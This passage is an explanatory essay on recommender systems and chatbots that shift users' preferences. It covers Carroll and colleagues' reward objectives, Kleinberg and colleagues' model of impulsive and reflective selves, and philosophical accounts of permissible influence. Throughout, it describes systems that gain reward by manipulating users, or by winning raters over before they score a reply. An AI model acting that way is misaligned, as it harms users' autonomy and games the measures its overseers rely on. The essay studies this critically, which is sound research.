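Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to optimising real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. In the example, B gives a higher total reward over as few as two rounds, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with one permanent change: if the changed user yields a higher average reward per round than any policy could get from the unchanged user, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

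Under final reward, even one round is enough, because the user afterwards rates the single serving of B a 3. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. The rater judges a reply after reading it, so the reply can win the rater over before it is scored.

Maximising real-time reward can lead a system to act in ways that no version of the user wants. In one of Carroll and colleagues' cases, an unchanged user values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while an influenced user values them at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Over ten rounds, leaving the user alone earns 50, but influencing them for nine rounds and stopping in the tenth earns 185. The whole gain comes from the influenced user rating both options higher.

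Adding up a user's rewards over time assumes that a 3 reported later means three times as much as a 1 reported earlier. Nobody has a way to check this. A person who becomes more excitable may report larger numbers without being any better off.

### Objectives that protect one version of the user

In the example, judging everything by the user's initial preferences removes the incentive to change them, and the system serves A. But if the user had arrived already valuing B at 3, the same objective would favour B for all ten rounds. Carroll and colleagues call the risk of entrenching initial preferences "reward lock-in". In their main example, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system that judges by his initial preferences will keep him one, and will lead him back if he loses interest. Asking him again from time to time what he prefers may not help, because if the system has kept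 him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

Optimising initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him because he values poetry highly. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps him at it because it still evaluates his life by his initial preferences.

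A designer could instead optimise for the preferences of an idealised version of the user, such as one who is well informed and free of cognitive biases. That would settle the matter if anyone could find out what this person wants, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can. They point out that one philosophical account of the ideal judge, Roderick Firth's, requires omniscience.

The myopic objective avoids B only because B has no value the first time it is shown. Clickbait, in contrast, gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a myopic system shows it and a long-horizon system may not. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

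Retraining can also give a seemingly myopic system a long horizon, much like the outer loops in the fourth section. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that ranks each video by the predicted watch time of the whole session. They show that if engineers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it learns the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning.

### Objectives that depend on what "doing nothing" means

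Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare what happens with the system to what would happen without it. They differ in how they treat changes that would have happened anyway. If a friend was going to introduce the user to B after the fifth round, the first two objectives would have the system serve A five times and then B five times, for a total of 20. ParetoUD would still require A throughout, because it scores all ten rounds by the user's initial preferences, under which that sequence would total only 5. The penalty on predicted shifts and the path-specific objectives in the fourth section resemble natural shifts reward.

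ParetoUD permits some influence. If the initial user valued A and B equally at 1, always serving B would score 10 with the initial user and 30 with the changed one, so neither would object. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's future selves, one a cook and the other a teacher, disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to staying undecided, and so does Taylor now. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career.

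Such agreement is rare. Across five examples from Carroll and colleagues, the constrained objective led to inaction in all five and ParetoUD in four. They conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

How cautious these objectives are also depends on what the new system is compared with. If an older feed would have shown the user B in every round, the user's preferences would change even without the new system. ParetoUD and the constrained objective would then require B in every round, and natural shifts reward would favour B from the second round on. For a social media feed, "doing nothing" could mean an empty page, posts in chronological order, or last year's ranking. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. A company free to choose the definition could justify almost any feed under these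 three objectives.

### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

Before his preferences change, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes the theories, he values being left alone at −100 and being shown more of them at 100. Most people would say the system should leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised, she will be glad of it and want more. Many people would approve, although the nudge may be paternalistic.

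No formula that uses only these numbers can stop the system in Bob's case and allow it in Diana's. In the ten-round example, the numbers would be the same whether B was opera or online gambling. A designer could put more detail into the model, such as whether the new beliefs are true, but would first have to decide which details matter. This is easy to do by hand in one simple case, but a system that handles millions of different conversations needs a rule that works in all of them.

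### Fixed preferences in conflict

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how engagement can mislead even when preferences never change. In its model, each person has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The paper compares the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take it away.

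Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self for as long as that self is still interested, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. With probability p, the item also hooks the impulsive self, and the user carries on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

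items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows some results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| q | p | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |
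| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two of these users watch five items per session, but one gets ten times as much value from them as the other. A company that counts only items can't tell the two users apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises to six items at p = 0.8, where the session is worth nothing to the user, and then drops to zero because the user quits.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when the user has no impulsive self (p = 0). With v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, the user watches ten items but gets a value of only 2. This happens when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

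Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour. They suggest several ways to find out how moreish the content is. The platform can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are another warning sign. The platform can also show a break reminder, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people leave then, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.

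In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this approach prioritises the reflective self. It works well if that self stays the same, but the model doesn't explain where its preferences come from. Replacing clicks with satisfaction surveys would therefore help the user who regrets watching five items, but it wouldn't settle what to optimise in the ten-round example, where the changed user would sincerely rate B highly.

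### What evidence would favour each model?

Both models can produce the same rise in engagement, but they differ in what the user thinks of it afterwards and in which effects last after the feed is removed.

| Observation | Fixed but conflicting selves | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Considered opinion of B, before and after months of exposure | stays the same | rises |
| Break reminder during a session | many people leave | few people leave |
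| Offer of a voluntary time limit | many people accept | few people accept |
| Choice of B outside the feed, months later, against a randomised comparison group | no difference | more people choose B |

In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's smartphone experiment, people were willing to limit their own use, which suggests a conflict between selves. But their use also stayed lower after the payments to cut back had ended, which a model of unchanging users can't explain. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their model treats users as static and leaves out habit formation.

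A combined model could explain both results. Exposure might strengthen the impulsive self's habit, and so raise p, without changing the reflective self's preferences. People would then use an app more and more while their opinion of it stayed the same. To detect this, researchers would have to vary feeds at random, record what people do, and repeatedly ask for their considered opinions. The designer can use those opinions as the standard if they stay the same, but if they change with the feed, the designer again has to decide whose judgement counts.

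### Philosophers on changing selves

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it adjusts to what is available without the person being aware of it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to shape what they want. The fox's contentment is poor evidence that he has lost nothing. Similarly, if a feed stops showing long documentaries and a viewer gradually decides they were dull anyway, a satisfaction survey will show no loss.

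In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should decide when the options would change their values. He proposes taking a weighted average of what the person's past, present and future selves value. In the ten-round example, suppose the initial user's values have weight w and the final user's have weight 1 − w. Each serving of B then scores 3(1 − w), against 1 for A, so B is better if w is less than two thirds. Like real-time reward, this calculation requires the values of the different selves to be on a common scale.

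In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that people can always work out such values in advance. Someone who has never had a child can't fully know what it is like, and having one may change what they care about most. On this view, the initial user's 0 for B may reflect ignorance instead of dislike, and a system optimising initial reward would keep using that 0 permanently. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A recommender could ask its users the same question, provided it told them honestly what had happened to others who said yes.

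Pettigrew and Paul write about people who choose for themselves, whereas a platform chooses for someone else and may earn more from one outcome than the other. Even if it would be rational for a user to take up B, that doesn't entitle the platform to bring this about without asking.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, questions whether all these calculations should start from preferences. It criticises the view that a system is aligned with a person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences. It argues that preferences aren't basic, whether as a description of people, as something to learn about them or as the standard of what is good for them. It proposes instead that AI systems follow norms that suit their social role and that the people affected agree on.

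This can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's where the numbers couldn't. A personal trainer's job includes changing what a client feels like doing, as both trainer and client know, while a news feed's job doesn't include converting people to conspiracy theories. But people disagree about what a feed is for, and if the company defines the role, it can define it as keeping people entertained for as long as possible.

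### Which changes are permissible?

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference that the ten-round example leaves out. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, such as a gambler's wish not to want to gamble. A preference-change preference is about how preferences come about. For example, someone may be happy to acquire a love of opera from a friend but not from subliminal messages. Only the preference-change preference rules out the messages, because the resulting love of opera would be the same either way.

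A DR-MDP cannot directly express either kind, because its reward functions rate actions and states of the world but not the move from one cognitive state to another. This limitation, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, makes ParetoUD stricter than it needs to be. For example, a user who would love to become an opera fan may still value tonight's opera at 0, and ParetoUD would then forbid the change the user hopes for.

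Franklin and colleagues also collect several accounts of what makes influence acceptable. According to Cass Sunstein, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Subliminal messages are manipulative by this definition, but it may be too broad, because it also covers how many people came to love the songs they heard over and over as teenagers, usually without reflecting on it.

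Ben Colburn argues that hidden influences on preferences interfere with people's autonomy, because people who don't know what caused a preference can't correctly understand why they have it. Learning and deliberate self-improvement pass this test, while covert manipulation and induced addiction fail it. Recommenders fall somewhere in between, because users see every video but don't know why the system chose it or how earlier videos have affected them.

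A third approach is to judge influence by whose interests it serves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend guidance that helps people reach their own goals without changing those goals. That rule is useful for a break reminder or a savings plan, but not once the goals themselves are changing.

Franklin and colleagues call for a new field, "preference science", to work out when changing someone's preferences is acceptable, rather than combining these accounts into a test. They caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man's vague wish that he liked poetry wouldn't by itself justify weakening his love of football.

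### When influence produces the endorsement

The most natural test of a preference change is to ask people whether they endorse it on reflection. Diana would probably say yes, and a gambler who hates his habit would say no. This test leaves the judgement to the people affected and works for tastes as well as opinions.

However, the influence that changes a user's preferences can also produce the user's endorsement of the change. In the ten-round example, the final user prefers a history of B to a history of A by 30 to 10, and may still do so after long thought. If there were an item C that worked exactly like B, a user whom the system had converted to C would endorse C just as firmly. If every successful conversion passes the endorsement test, passing it gives no reason to choose one conversion over another, or over no conversion.

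Careful reflection doesn't necessarily help. Bob may spend weeks checking his new beliefs against articles that the same feed selected. Philosophers often try to solve this by requiring that people reflect with full information, enough time and no pressure. But Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions themselves express meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

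Asking people to choose a feed may itself change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research, going back to a 1956 study by the psychologist Jack Brehm, on how choosing something can change how much a person likes it. It also cites a critical review of the methods behind such findings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, people may endorse a feed partly because they have just chosen it.

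A person's approval of a change in their preferences can still be evidence that the change was good, even if the change helped produce that approval. All preferences have causes. An adult who is grateful for having learned to read owes that gratitude partly to school, and it would be absurd to dismiss it for that reason. The test is whether the process would have led the person to approve of the change however good or bad it was. A good teacher's methods work better for true claims than for false ones, and give pupils the means to disagree. A feed that shows a user only evidence for a theory would leave them equally sure of it whether it was true or false.

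Two common safeguards address part of the problem. A platform can ask for the user's consent before the change, when the platform hasn't yet influenced the answer, although the user may not know what they are agreeing to. It can also ask again after the user has spent some months away from the feed. This would reveal a passing enthusiasm, but a preference that has crossed a threshold and now sustains itself would persist through the break, whether or not the change was good for the user.

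An experiment could measure how far users' endorsement of content depends on the content itself rather than on their exposure to it. A platform could give random groups of users three months of extra exposure to different kinds of content, some recommended by experienced users and some picked arbitrarily. If users endorsed the arbitrary kinds just as often, their endorsement would mainly reflect the exposure. If they endorsed the recommended kinds more often, their endorsement would partly reflect the content, and the platform could give it some weight.
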